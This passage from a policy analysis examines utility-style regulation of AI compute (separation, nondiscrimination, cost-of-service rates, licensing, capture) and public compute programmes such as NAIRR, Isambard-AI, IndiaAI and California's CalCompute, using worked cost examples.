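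Violations are also hard to find. A regulator has to audit prices and waiting times or rely on complaints, and *An Antimonopoly Approach* notes that customers may be afraid to report a company whose machines they depend on.

Equal prices can still leave a rival at a disadvantage. Suppose a cloud company spends $2 to supply an hour of chip time and charges everyone $3, including its own AI laboratory. If that hour produces a service that sells for $3.20, a rival developer has 20 cents left to pay its staff. The laboratory also has 20 cents on paper, but its parent company keeps the $1 markup on the chip time. The group could therefore cut the price of the service to $2.90 and still make money, while a rival matching that price would make a loss.

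Lawyers call this a price squeeze, and American antitrust law does little about it. *Antimonopoly & Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2023), an early draft of the same article, describes a case in which rival internet providers accused AT&T of charging them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2009 because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them. A legislature could prevent a squeeze by regulating the wholesale price or by forbidding the owner to compete with its customers.

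### Structural separation

Starting twelve months after enactment, Ramzanali's bill would bar a cloud company from owning, controlling or having a beneficial interest in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software services. The cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations. The separated companies could not share directors or staff.

Congress has required such separations before. In 1906 it barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that they could not favour their own coal mines, for example. In 1933 it separated commercial banking from investment banking. Telecoms rules also kept the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service, out of the "computer utility" business, an early version of the cloud. An article on CircleID calls the decision behind those rules arguably right because it allowed the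 internet to come into being.

Separation is attractive mainly because it is easier to enforce than nondiscrimination. A regulator has to find out who owns what rather than examine thousands of prices. Separation might also contain financial losses. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* observes that internet companies and network builders worked in separate sectors during the dot-com boom, whereas today's AI companies are entangled across every layer from chips to applications. *After the AI Crash*, the March 2026 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 banking law.

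But the bill could backfire at a site like Colossus 2. SpaceXAI would have to choose between its models and its rental business. If it kept the models, it could escape the law by using all its chips itself, since the bill does not cover private clouds. Anthropic would then lose a supplier. Ramzanali accepts that excluding private clouds leaves some vertical integration in place, citing Meta's own data centres, but does not discuss owners withdrawing from the rental market. Railways have needed federal permission to abandon a line since 1920. None of the bill's three sections on competition contains a comparable rule for chips, and a drafter should probably add one.

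The wording is also broad. Almost every large business now uses an AI model, including Amazon's shops and Google's search engine, so the bill, read literally, would separate Amazon's cloud from the rest of Amazon, not just from its AI laboratory. Ramzanali seems to welcome this, since he gives the example of a standalone Amazon Web Services. A legislature that wanted a narrower separation would have to list the businesses that an owner of compute must give up.

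Companies have escaped separation rules by rearranging their ownership. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could carry coal from a mining company in which it merely owned shares, which left much of the 1906 rule without effect. The bill addresses this with two tests. A holding of 25% counts as control, and a smaller holding counts as a beneficial interest if it gives the holder access to competitively sensitive information or influence over strategic decisions. Ramzanali put Alphabet's stake in Anthropic at 14% in 2025, so the outcome for Google would depend on what rights came with the shares. He cites a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found partnerships of this kind involved information sharing, exclusivity and some control.

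American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* argues that the current structure of the cloud market lowers costs for businesses, and that regulators should use antitrust law against specific bad practices instead of requiring separation. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that antitrust cases come too late, proceed one company at a time, and depend on judges who have narrowed the law. But they accept part of the efficiency argument and would not separate chip design from cloud computing for now, because combining the two may be beneficial, as it arguably has been at Google.

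Ramzanali adds that shareholders might gain from a break-up, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have separated their cloud businesses at any time, and haven't. Either their managers like running large companies or combining the businesses creates value, so a legislature shouldn't assume that separating them would lose nothing.

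### Cost-of-service rates

Separation removes the owner's reason to favour its own laboratory, but the owner can still charge everyone too much. Rate regulation deals with this directly. Congress gave a federal commission the power to cap railway rates in 1906, and American state commissions still set many electricity prices by adding up the supplier's costs:

required revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × capital not yet recovered)

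Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment. The return applies only to the part of the purchase price that customers have not yet paid back. Dividing the required revenue by the expected hours of use gives the price per hour.

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion and lasts five years. Running costs are $500 million a year, the regulator allows a 9% return, and customers use the chips 80% of the time.

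- Depreciation is $4 billion ÷ 5 = $800 million a year.
- The return in the first year is 9% of $4 billion, or $360 million.
- Required revenue is $500 million + $800 million + $360 million = $1.66 billion.
- Customers use 100,000 × 8,760 × 0.8 = 700.8 million chip-hours.
- The rate is $1.66 billion ÷ 700.8 million, or about $2.37 per chip-hour.

The result depends heavily on a few assumptions that the owner and its customers would dispute. The table changes them one at a time.

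| Assumption changed | First-year rate per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.37 |
| Chips last three years | $3.13 |
| Chips last six years | $2.18 |
| Allowed return of 12% | $2.54 |
| 60% use | $3.16 |
| $1.5 billion of buildings added, lasting 20 years | $2.67 |

Rate cases for electricity companies often centre on the allowed return, but for compute the assumed life of the chips would matter more. Raising the return from 9% to 12% adds 17 cents, while cutting the life from five years to three adds 76 cents. Nobody yet knows what chip life is right to assume. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half, and some investors argued that AI chips lose most of their value within three years.

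The other inputs are easier to check against real figures. An H100 cost $40,000 in 2022, so $4 billion would have bought 100,000 of them but no buildings or networking equipment. Each H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so the cluster would need 140 megawatts. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $86 million a year, or 12 cents per chip-hour. Even doubling the electricity price would therefore matter much less than the chips becoming obsolete a year early.

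Market prices do not follow this formula. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023, when chips were scarce, and for around $2 by late 2024. A ceiling of $2.37 would have saved customers a lot of money in 2023, but it would not have increased the supply of chips, so someone would have had to decide who got them. By late 2024, the ceiling would have had no effect on the cheaper suppliers.

Prices set by contract are harder to judge. At the example cluster's cost of $16,600 per chip per year, Anthropic's payment of up to $15 billion a year would cover about 900,000 H100-equivalents. To tell whether Anthropic pays more than cost, a regulator would need to know how many chips the contract includes and what SpaceXAI paid for them.

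Rapid technical progress causes another problem. In the example, the regulated rate falls slowly as customers pay back the capital, from $2.37 in the first year to $1.96 in the fifth. Suppose the market price of the same computing also starts at $2.37 but falls by a quarter each year. By the fifth year it is 75 cents, barely more than the 71 cents per hour that the cluster costs to run. If customers can leave, they will, and the owner won't recover its investment.

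The regulator could instead let the owner recover more of its money early. A rate that starts at $3.41 and falls by a quarter each year, to $1.08 in the fifth, would give the owner the same 9% return. Early customers would pay 44% more, and the regulator would have to forecast how fast chips lose their value. If it guessed wrong, either the owner or the customers would lose hundreds of millions of dollars on this cluster alone.

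Neither of the two main designs relies on this tool. Ramzanali's bill sets no rates, and *An Antimonopoly Approach* describes rate-setting as something regulators have sometimes added to nondiscrimination rules. This caution seems right, but a regulator could still use the calculation as a benchmark, for example to investigate an owner that charges outside developers several times its costs.

### Interoperability and data portability

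Portability lets a customer move its data to another provider, and interoperability lets it use several providers together. The bill would require a cloud company to transfer a customer's data on request, for free and without undue delay. Each year NIST would publish a list of widely used products that could feasibly work with rivals' versions, and cloud companies would have to make those products interoperable, using open standards where possible.

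Ramzanali imagines a life-science company that uses Amazon's cloud for most purposes. With interoperability, it could analyse its business on Microsoft's specialised software, train genetic models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and run the finished models at Google. By contrast, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator describes a start-up that uses free credits to build its product on Amazon's cloud. The start-up later finds that the cloud's built-in model service does not offer OpenAI's or Google's leading models, but by then leaving is expensive.

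Telephone regulation is the precedent. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required phone companies to connect with each other's networks and to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. It also required established companies to share parts of their local networks with new competitors, but Verizon was slow to fill competitors' orders, and in 2000 it paid $3 million to the government and $10 million to competitors as a result. A dominant company has little reason to make its rivals' connections work well, and a delay of a few weeks can cost a small rival more than the dominant company eventually pays in fines.

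Interoperability would help frontier developers less, because chip-specific software and the shortage of spare clusters tie them to a supplier more than the cost of moving data does. Open standards for ordinary cloud services would not remove either obstacle.

### Licensing of entry

A licensing law would require a company to get permission before it opened a cluster or rented it out. The regulator could check the company's security, finances and ownership, attach conditions such as a duty to serve, and withdraw the licence after serious breaches. Bank charters work on broadly these terms. Ramzanali notes that American restrictions on foreign ownership are often conditions of a licence. Cloud companies need no licence, so his bill would restrict ownership by foreign adversaries directly, with a threshold of 25%.

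When licensing fails, it is usually because licences protect the companies that already have them. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to the US Civil Aeronautics Board to start scheduled domestic airlines, and the board approved none of them. The law required the board to consider whether the public needed the new service, and existing airlines could always argue that the public did not.

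Early advocates of licences that restrict entry seem to have become less supportive of them. Sitaraman and Narechania proposed licences in their 2023 brief, but *An Antimonopoly Approach* (2024) leaves entry restrictions out of its list of utility tools. It mentions licensing the users of clouds or models to stop dangerous uses, and warns that compliance costs could raise barriers to entry. If a legislature wants licences for safety reasons, it should require the regulator to approve every applicant that meets published security standards, regardless of whether the market needs another supplier.

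### Investment, innovation and China

Companies that own infrastructure often argue that they will build less of it if they have to share it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about Verizon's duties to its competitors, that forcing a company to share the source of its advantage may discourage the company, its rivals or both from investing.

The objection is most convincing against rate regulation. Suppose a new cluster has an even chance of returning 25% a year in a boom or losing 5% a year in a slump, for an average of 10%. If a regulator caps the return at 9% and leaves the owner to bear the losses, the average falls to 2%, which few investors would accept. Electricity companies can accept capped returns because most of their customers cannot leave and regulators let them recover reasonable costs even in bad years. Compute owners would lack this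 protection unless the regulator allowed a higher return or made customers pay for idle chips.

Nondiscrimination preserves more of the incentive to build, since the owner still sets prices and keeps the profits. But the owner could lose some special deals with favoured partners, which sometimes help finance construction.

The effect of separation is less certain. Ramzanali describes the parents of the big cloud companies as having "deep pockets", and a separated cloud company could no longer draw on its parent's money. But a cloud business can also fund its parent. Amazon's cloud business earned about 60% of the company's operating income in the year to March 2025, and after a separation it could invest all of that income itself.

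Supporters of regulation reply that investment by customers matters too. *An Antimonopoly Approach* argues that a company controlling an essential service can discourage investment in the markets that depend on it, and cites economists who have modelled "kill zones" where investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform would probably crush. It also argues that rules preventing the owners of internet connections from favouring their own applications helped online businesses grow. The internet is a good precedent for nondiscrimination and separation, but offers little evidence about rate regulation.

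Some opponents also argue that any restraint on leading American companies will cause the United States to lose to China. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) rejects this view, arguing that publicly owned systems and utility-style regulation would serve national security better than relying on unregulated companies.

The China objection mostly depends on the investment objection. If regulation led companies to build fewer data centres, American developers would have less compute and the China objection would be correct. But a nondiscrimination duty would mainly change which developers get the chips, and China seems unlikely to gain if a Texas start-up gets some that would have gone to Microsoft's favoured partner. Separation is riskier because reorganising three of the world's largest cloud companies within twelve months could disrupt construction,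 though a longer deadline would reduce that risk.

### Whether regulators can keep up

Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that government-minded policy papers often rest on ideas six months out of date, "an eternity in the AI industry". Epoch AI's figures support him on the pace of change, since the size of the largest AI data centre doubles about every seven months. An American electricity company can wait nine months or more for a decision on its rates. A compute regulator that slow would often set prices for clusters that were no longer among the largest.

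Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the structure of the industry does not change quickly, even though the technology does. They also warn that waiting can make regulation impossible, because regulators know too little to act early in a technology's life, and by the time they know enough, the industry has become too powerful to regulate. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the scholar who described it in 1980.

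Their reply is convincing for separation and nondiscrimination. A rule against favouring your own laboratory made as much sense in 2023 as it does now, regardless of which chips companies used. The reply is not convincing for rate regulation, which needs current figures for the cost, use and lifespan of equipment. The structure is also less stable than they suggest, since SpaceXAI went from using its own clusters to renting them to competitors within a few years.

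Nie and colleagues would start by having the state commissions that regulate electricity companies enforce transparent pricing, nondiscrimination and interoperability in the cloud. This would save time, because the commissions already hold hearings, collect accounts and hear complaints. But a customer in California can rent chips in Tennessee as easily as at home. Companies could face conflicting duties in different states, or build in whichever state regulated least. A state might do better to begin with transparency, since other states' customers and regulators could use the published prices too.

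### Overbuilding

Rate regulation can also encourage too much investment, which economists call the Averch-Johnson effect. In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated company has a reason to use too much capital if its allowed return is higher than what it pays for capital. The company earns a profit on equipment but only recovers its spending on staff.

Suppose the owner of the example cluster wants to do 10% more work. It could pay engineers $60 million a year to make its software more efficient, or buy 10,000 more chips for $400 million. The chips would add $166 million to customers' bills in the first year: $80 million of depreciation, $36 million of return and $50 million of running costs. If the owner can raise capital at 7% and the regulator allows a 9% return, the owner makes an extra profit of $8 million that year from the chips and none from the engineers. It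 would therefore prefer the chips, even though they cost customers $106 million more.

Much of the recent growth in useful AI capacity has come from better use of existing chips, and a cloud industry with guaranteed returns would have less reason to look for such gains. However, statistical studies of electricity companies have found mixed evidence for this effect, and it weakens when customers can switch to a cheaper supplier.

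Regulators have developed several defences. They can refuse to let a company recover the cost of unnecessary or unused equipment. They can also set a price cap for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves, as Britain did when it privatised British Telecom in 1984. The engineers would then be the better choice for the owner as well. But a price cap for compute would need a forecast of how fast costs will fall, the same forecast that makes depreciation so difficult.

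None of this applies to a law that requires only separation or nondiscrimination. Those rules do not guarantee the owner a return, so the owner has to pay for its own mistakes.

### Capture of the regulator

Regulated companies have often become comfortable with their regulators. In 1892 a railway president asked Richard Olney, a lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, about abolishing the commission that Congress had created to supervise railways. Olney advised against it, explaining that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision but that its supervision was almost entirely nominal.

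In a much cruder recent case, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid $4.3 million to a man who was about to become chair of the state's utility commission, in return for help with its interests there. It had also put about $60 million into a scheme that won a bailout of over a billion dollars for two nuclear power plants. Much of the money went through a nonprofit group that did not have to name its donors, so the state's ordinary lobbying records would not have revealed it.

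The danger depends on how much discretion the regulator has. A commission that sets a rate for compute makes dozens of technical judgments, and in the example cluster, the judgment about how long the chips will last is alone worth $533 million in first-year revenue. The owner would send experts to every hearing, while its smaller customers might not know about them. Licensing offers similar opportunities for influence. A ban on owning both a cloud and an AI laboratory leaves the regulator fewer decisions, although the companies would still lobby hard over definitions and exemptions.

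Ramzanali's bill limits NIST's influence over separation fairly well. NIST would publish a report on the common categories of cloud products, but the ban would take effect after twelve months regardless. NIST would have more influence over the interoperability rules, because it would decide each year which products they cover. A cloud company that kept a profitable product off the list could keep it closed to competitors.

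Narechania and Sitaraman would answer that the industry already has great political influence without regulation, and that courts, the main alternative, are slower and less expert. This is a reasonable argument for having a regulator, and also a reason to give it clear rules and few decisions about individual companies.

### What access rules leave out

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Public Utility for What?* (2026) that utility law leaves important decisions to the companies, whereas industry thinks it interferes too much. In her view, it is good at securing access to a service and dividing work between government and business, but does much less to regulate how companies design infrastructure and what they put into it.

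Her examples are electricity and water. A regulator can make sure that every household gets electricity at a fair price without asking whether it comes from coal or wind. A town can charge a fair price for water while emptying the aquifer beneath it. When governments tried to change such systems, established companies that benefited from the existing rules were among the loudest opponents. Governments relied heavily on other laws, such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, to reduce the damage.

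Cohen's main concern in AI is data. She argues that models produce false or antisocial material partly because developers train them on data from online platforms designed to track people and hold their attention. Equal access to compute would not address this, since developers with fairly priced chips could still train on the same poor data. She suggests starting with disclosure of what datasets contain and how companies assemble them.

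She calls proposals for wider access to compute "surely good ideas", but warns against making AI even more dependent on huge centralised clusters. Some chips are designed for developers with a large cluster and a lot of energy, but others are not. A law that makes large clusters cheaper and more widely available might lead developers to choose methods that need them over cheaper ones. The nondiscrimination duty, the separation rule and the rate calculation are all designed on the premise that AI runs in data centres.

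Utility law addresses these questions a little more than Cohen suggests. Many American states require electricity companies to submit long-term plans showing which power stations they intend to build and what alternatives they considered, and many set a minimum share of renewable energy. A compute statute could similarly require the largest owners to publish their construction plans, expected energy sources and reasons for choosing a bigger cluster over more efficient software. This would address part of her concern about design and give the regulator some warning of overbuilding. Her concern about training data would still require a separate law that applied to developers, whether or not they owned chips.

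## Building publicly owned compute, or buying a public share of private compute

Utility rules settle who may rent compute and on what terms, but, as Cohen complains, they still let the companies choose what to build and what to use it for. A government that wants to make some of those choices has to build or buy a cluster, or acquire shares in companies that already have one.

### Four families of public compute

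Governments have paid for supercomputers since the early days of the technology, mostly for science and defence. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, count any programme as public compute if it uses government money to give particular groups access to computing. They sort the programmes into four families:

- General-purpose direct provision means a large public machine for many kinds of work, like the US Department of Energy's supercomputers. It serves science well, but can spread money thinly across different types of hardware.
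- AI-focused direct provision means machines designed for AI, usually with staff to help users. It can strengthen the dominant chip and cloud companies if the government does nothing else about them.
- Decentralised provision uses public money to connect many smaller facilities, whether public or private. China's city-owned data centres are an example. Nobody has yet shown that it works with very large investments.
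- Market-based provision gives users vouchers or subsidies to spend with commercial suppliers. It is quick to start, but may simply subsidise incumbents, and the country remains as dependent on them as before.

When funding for compute vouchers runs out, the public owns none of the machines. A bill that promises "public compute" should therefore state whether the public will own them.

### What governments have built so far

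The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot connected researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and that NSF is now making it permanent. NSF says NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, with help from over 25 private partners. About a year earlier, the count was 500 projects and 5,000 students, according to GovCIO's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

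NSF mostly uses NAIRR to coordinate machines that universities, federal agencies and companies already run, although Davies and Vipra class NAIRR as direct provision. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads NAIRR's new operations centre, together with a university computing centre in Texas. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists the award as up to $35 million over up to five years, none of which can be spent on hardware. Bennet's (2026) *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* reports that a separate $100 million programme will begin with ten state and regional hubs. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years.

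New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities and research institutes with a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in 2024 with $400 million in funding, of which the state promised up to $275 million. Later additions took the total above $500 million. Its first machine, Alpha, had 96 H100 chips. The state says its successor, Beta, trains models about 11 times as fast, which makes it roughly equal to 1,000 H100s. Only researchers at member institutions can use the machines.

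Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened fully in July 2025. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, uses Intel chips. Researchers and small companies can apply for free time on the machines. Early projects included work on cancer diagnosis and new materials. The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

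By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", which are support centres attached to public supercomputers that offer start-ups and researchers free or cheap computing time. The largest of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips and cost roughly €500 million. The EU also wants up to five "gigafactories" of around 100,000 chips each, and has proposed a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Consortia proposed 60 sites for gigafactories in 2025. Private investors would own a large part of them, so they would be public infrastructure only in a limited sense.

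India subsidises the use of privately owned chips. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, less than half of it for compute. By late 2025 private data centres had made more than 38,000 chips available through the mission, at an average price to users of under a dollar an hour. The government gave Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months to train models for Indian languages. Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026, trained on chips the government does not own.

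### How far 1,000 chips go

The chip time available to each of these programmes limits what it could train. At the speed assumed earlier for one chip, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That is nearly eight years on 1,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. The table applies the same speed to every chip, which overstates the speed of programmes whose chips are in separate buildings.

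| Cluster or programme | Chips (H100 or similar) | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, Alpha | 96 | 83 years |
| Empire AI, Beta | about 1,000 | about 8 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 18 months |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 4 months |
| IndiaAI, if all its chips were linked | 38,000 | 11 weeks |
| Planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 2 days |

Even a training run of 10²⁶ operations is now well behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 times as many operations, which would occupy 1,000 chips for 75 years. The developer also needs compute for the experiments and failed runs that come before the final training run.

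Donations are smaller still. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) announces that the company, which rents out AI chips, is giving NAIRR a million H100 hours. That equals 114 chips running for a year, or about 1.4% of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

Most research needs far less compute than training a frontier model. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on proteins. The award is thousands of times smaller than a frontier training run. Doctoral students in Utah used another NAIRR machine to test whether language models stay accurate and trustworthy after compression.

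A cluster of 1,000 chips that is in use 80% of the time supplies about 7 million chip-hours a year, enough for 350 projects of 20,000 chip-hours each. Using the usual rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text, each project could train a model with a billion parameters on almost 5 trillion tokens, or fine-tune a much larger one.

The same cluster could also train one fairly large model. Swiss universities trained Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4.4 million chip-hours, so it would use 62% of the cluster's year and displace about 220 of the 350 projects. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models on performance, but argue that it is far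 ahead on transparency and respect for copyright. (This Sanders is Nathan, who writes about AI and democracy with the security expert Bruce Schneier.)

Running finished models is another realistic use. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time, 1,000 chips would produce 43 billion tokens a day, enough to give 860,000 people 50,000 tokens each. A state could serve all its employees this way if it had the right to run a good enough model on its own machines.

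A public cluster of about 1,000 chips is therefore enough for academic research, teaching, safety testing of models whose parameters researchers have, specialised models and some government services. It will not give the public a frontier model or affect the prices Anthropic pays for compute. A legislature that wants those things would need to plan for at least 100,000 chips, which at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion, excluding buildings.

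### Owner, budget and users

The operator can be a government agency, a university or a nonprofit consortium. Universities have run supercomputers for decades and know the researchers who will use them, but universities tend to favour academic work, so a city hospital or a small company may struggle to get computing time. Davies and Vipra find that most public programmes still mainly serve researchers. They suggest attaching conditions to access and offering the data and training that less experienced users need.

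Ownership doesn't save a state much money, so the main reason to own a cluster is to control who uses it and for what. In a smaller version of the earlier rate example, 1,000 chips would cost $40 million to buy and $5 million a year to run. A state that borrows at 4% and replaces the chips after five years would pay $14.6 million in the first year, made up of $8 million in depreciation, $5 million in running costs and $1.6 million in interest. At 80% use, that is $2.08 per chip-hour, compared with $2.37 for the private owner with its 9% return. If use falls to 60%, the state's cost rises to $2.78 per chip-hour, and it would have done better to rent.

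Governments find it easier to fund a new machine than to keep funding it. In August 2024, Britain's newly elected government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the AIRR, because its predecessor had announced them without setting the money aside. Five months later, it adopted the plan to expand the AIRR twentyfold. Davies and Vipra recommend long-term targets and budgets, with some flexibility in how to meet them.

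Steady funding matters more because chips age. At its recent pace, the largest AI site grows roughly 35-fold in three years, while a public cluster stays the same size. A university can still do good research on three-year-old chips, but a cluster meant to test the newest models may no longer be able to run them. The operator of the 1,000-chip cluster should set aside at least $8 million a year for new chips, ideally in a fund that the legislature cannot easily divert. Buying a fifth of the chips every year would also keep part of the cluster current, though the operator would have to run several generations of hardware together.

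The purpose of a public computer should determine its hardware. Climate and physics simulations need very precise arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic, and new AI chips increasingly give up precision for speed. A machine built to do both well costs more for either job than one built for that job alone.

The operator also has to ration computing time. According to slides from the NAIRR Pilot, there were over 600 requests and 350 approved projects by about March 2025, all for researchers based in the United States. Expert reviewers can choose the best proposals, but they are slow and often prefer established laboratories. Charging for time would be faster but would exclude many of the people the programme is meant to serve. A reasonable compromise is to give out small amounts automatically, review large requests, and reserve a fixed share for teaching and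 urgent safety work. If the operator publishes every large allocation, outsiders can see whether a politically connected company is getting more than its share.

### CalCompute

California's attempt at a public cluster began in February 2024 as part of SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. An early version would have required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create a public cloud cluster, CalCompute, mainly for research into the safe deployment of large AI models. The final version, which the Legislature passed, instead required a consortium to write a framework for such a cluster by 1 January 2026, and only if a budget provided money for it.

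Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected to the bill's safety rules, which he thought depended too much on a model's size and cost, but the veto also blocked CalCompute.

Wiener revived CalCompute in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law describes "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to operate it and train users, and requires the consortium to make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California. SB 53 set a new deadline of 1 January 2027 for the framework, but kept the condition that the CalCompute provisions would take effect only once the legislature funded them.

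StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out of its budget during the May 2026 review, so the Government Operations Agency did not assemble the consortium. An independent group that had been working with the agency then organised one with the agency's approval. Its director, Daniel Romo, says it includes researchers from seven California universities and other organisations such as Empire AI.

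The consortium expects to publish a report by 1 January 2027. It will cover what computing resources California already has, who still needs them and how institutions could share them. This is useful, but less than the design for a state cloud that SB 53 called for. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the official entry for the framework, still listed the January deadline and showed no filing.

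In the meantime, the Government Operations Agency, in a report on AI safety published on 16 November 2026, recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. The agency suggests funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which would check their models. This returns CalCompute to roughly the purpose it had in the early drafts of SB 1047.

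The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Investigators should not have to rely on the company they are investigating for computing power.

CalCompute would solve only part of this problem. METR used its credits to run one of OpenAI's models, and California's chips could not run that model unless OpenAI handed over the parameters. Testing closed models also requires a legal right of access, and the state could pay for that access out of the same surcharge.

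The surcharge might not raise enough, either. If developers paid verifiers $50 million a year, a made-up but plausible figure, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million and support about 340 chips. Supporting 1,000 chips would take a 29% surcharge. The income would also arrive late, because the verifier bill the legislature passed in 2026 gives the state until January 2028 to certify verifiers. And if developers can choose whether to hire a verifier, a surcharge gives them a reason not to. A small levy on all large frontier developers would avoid that problem and provide more predictable income.

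Meanwhile, California is buying more from private companies. In June 2026 Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. The discount helps agencies immediately, while CalCompute has yet to help them after nearly three years of bills. But the discount may not last, and it gives the state no say over the system.

### Whether governments should build at a larger scale

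In 2024, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator made a national security case for public AI that goes well beyond a research cluster. It argued that the government depends on a few suppliers, and that a publicly owned system would provide an alternative if one of them raised its prices, changed its terms or failed.

Lockwood's criticism that policy papers lag behind the industry matters more here than for regulation, because a government that builds compute has to choose the hardware. The Department of Energy asked for bids for its Frontier supercomputer in 2018, ordered it in 2019 and opened it to all users in 2023. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, installed the first 100,000 chips at Colossus in 122 days in 2024. A five-year procurement would now deliver a machine designed for models no longer in use.

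Governments can be quicker than that. Britain announced Isambard-AI in September 2023 and fully opened it less than two years later, partly because it put the machines in prefabricated units. But Isambard-AI has about 5% as many chips as the original Colossus. The government also has to hire people who can train models, and the companies can pay them several times as much as it can.

Lockwood is probably right that a government could not keep up with the leading developers, at least not without spending tens of billions of dollars a year. The Vanderbilt argument still supports building a smaller amount of public compute. An agency that can run a good model on its own secure machines can keep working during a dispute with a supplier, and its staff will know enough to tell when a contractor is overcharging. It only needs to run and adapt models, which takes far less compute than training the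 best one.

Another objection is that public money ends up with the companies whose power the programme is supposed to reduce. A $4 billion cluster that takes $500 million a year to run costs $6.5 billion over five years, and 62% of that is spent on equipment. If Nvidia makes the chips, much of the money goes to Nvidia. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both use its chips. Donations have a similar problem, since researchers who learn on one company's cloud are likely to keep using it.

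To address this danger, Davies and Vipra recommend shielding public compute strategies from industry lobbying, using procurement as part of a wider industrial policy, and combining public compute with other measures against market concentration. A government could reserve part of each order for chips from a second supplier, as Britain did with Dawn, and require software that works with more than one brand of chip. Both choices would be less convenient, because most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips. Public building and utility regulation work better together. A nondiscrimination duty would also help the public operator, which will need to rent extra capacity when its own machines are full.

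### Buying whole sites

A government could buy a cluster instead of building one. The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, so nationalising a single data centre would be lawful but expensive. At $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips at Colossus 2 would cost $59 billion, more than six times NSF's annual budget. The chips may cost less than this because SpaceXAI bought newer ones, but the estimate excludes the buildings and power supply.

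The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator wants the public to take over stranded data centres after a crash. These would cost less than new ones, but their chips may not be cheaper per year of use. Suppose the example cluster cost $4 billion new, its chips last five years, and a bankrupt owner offers it after three years at a 60% discount. The government would pay $1.6 billion for two years of use, or $800 million a year, the same as it would pay for new, faster chips. The buildings, grid connection and cooling would be better value because they last much longer.

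### A 50% public stake

Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would acquire half of many companies at once without paying for them. Before introducing it, Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that developers built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit everyone. The bill calls the measure an excise tax, but companies would pay it in newly issued shares.

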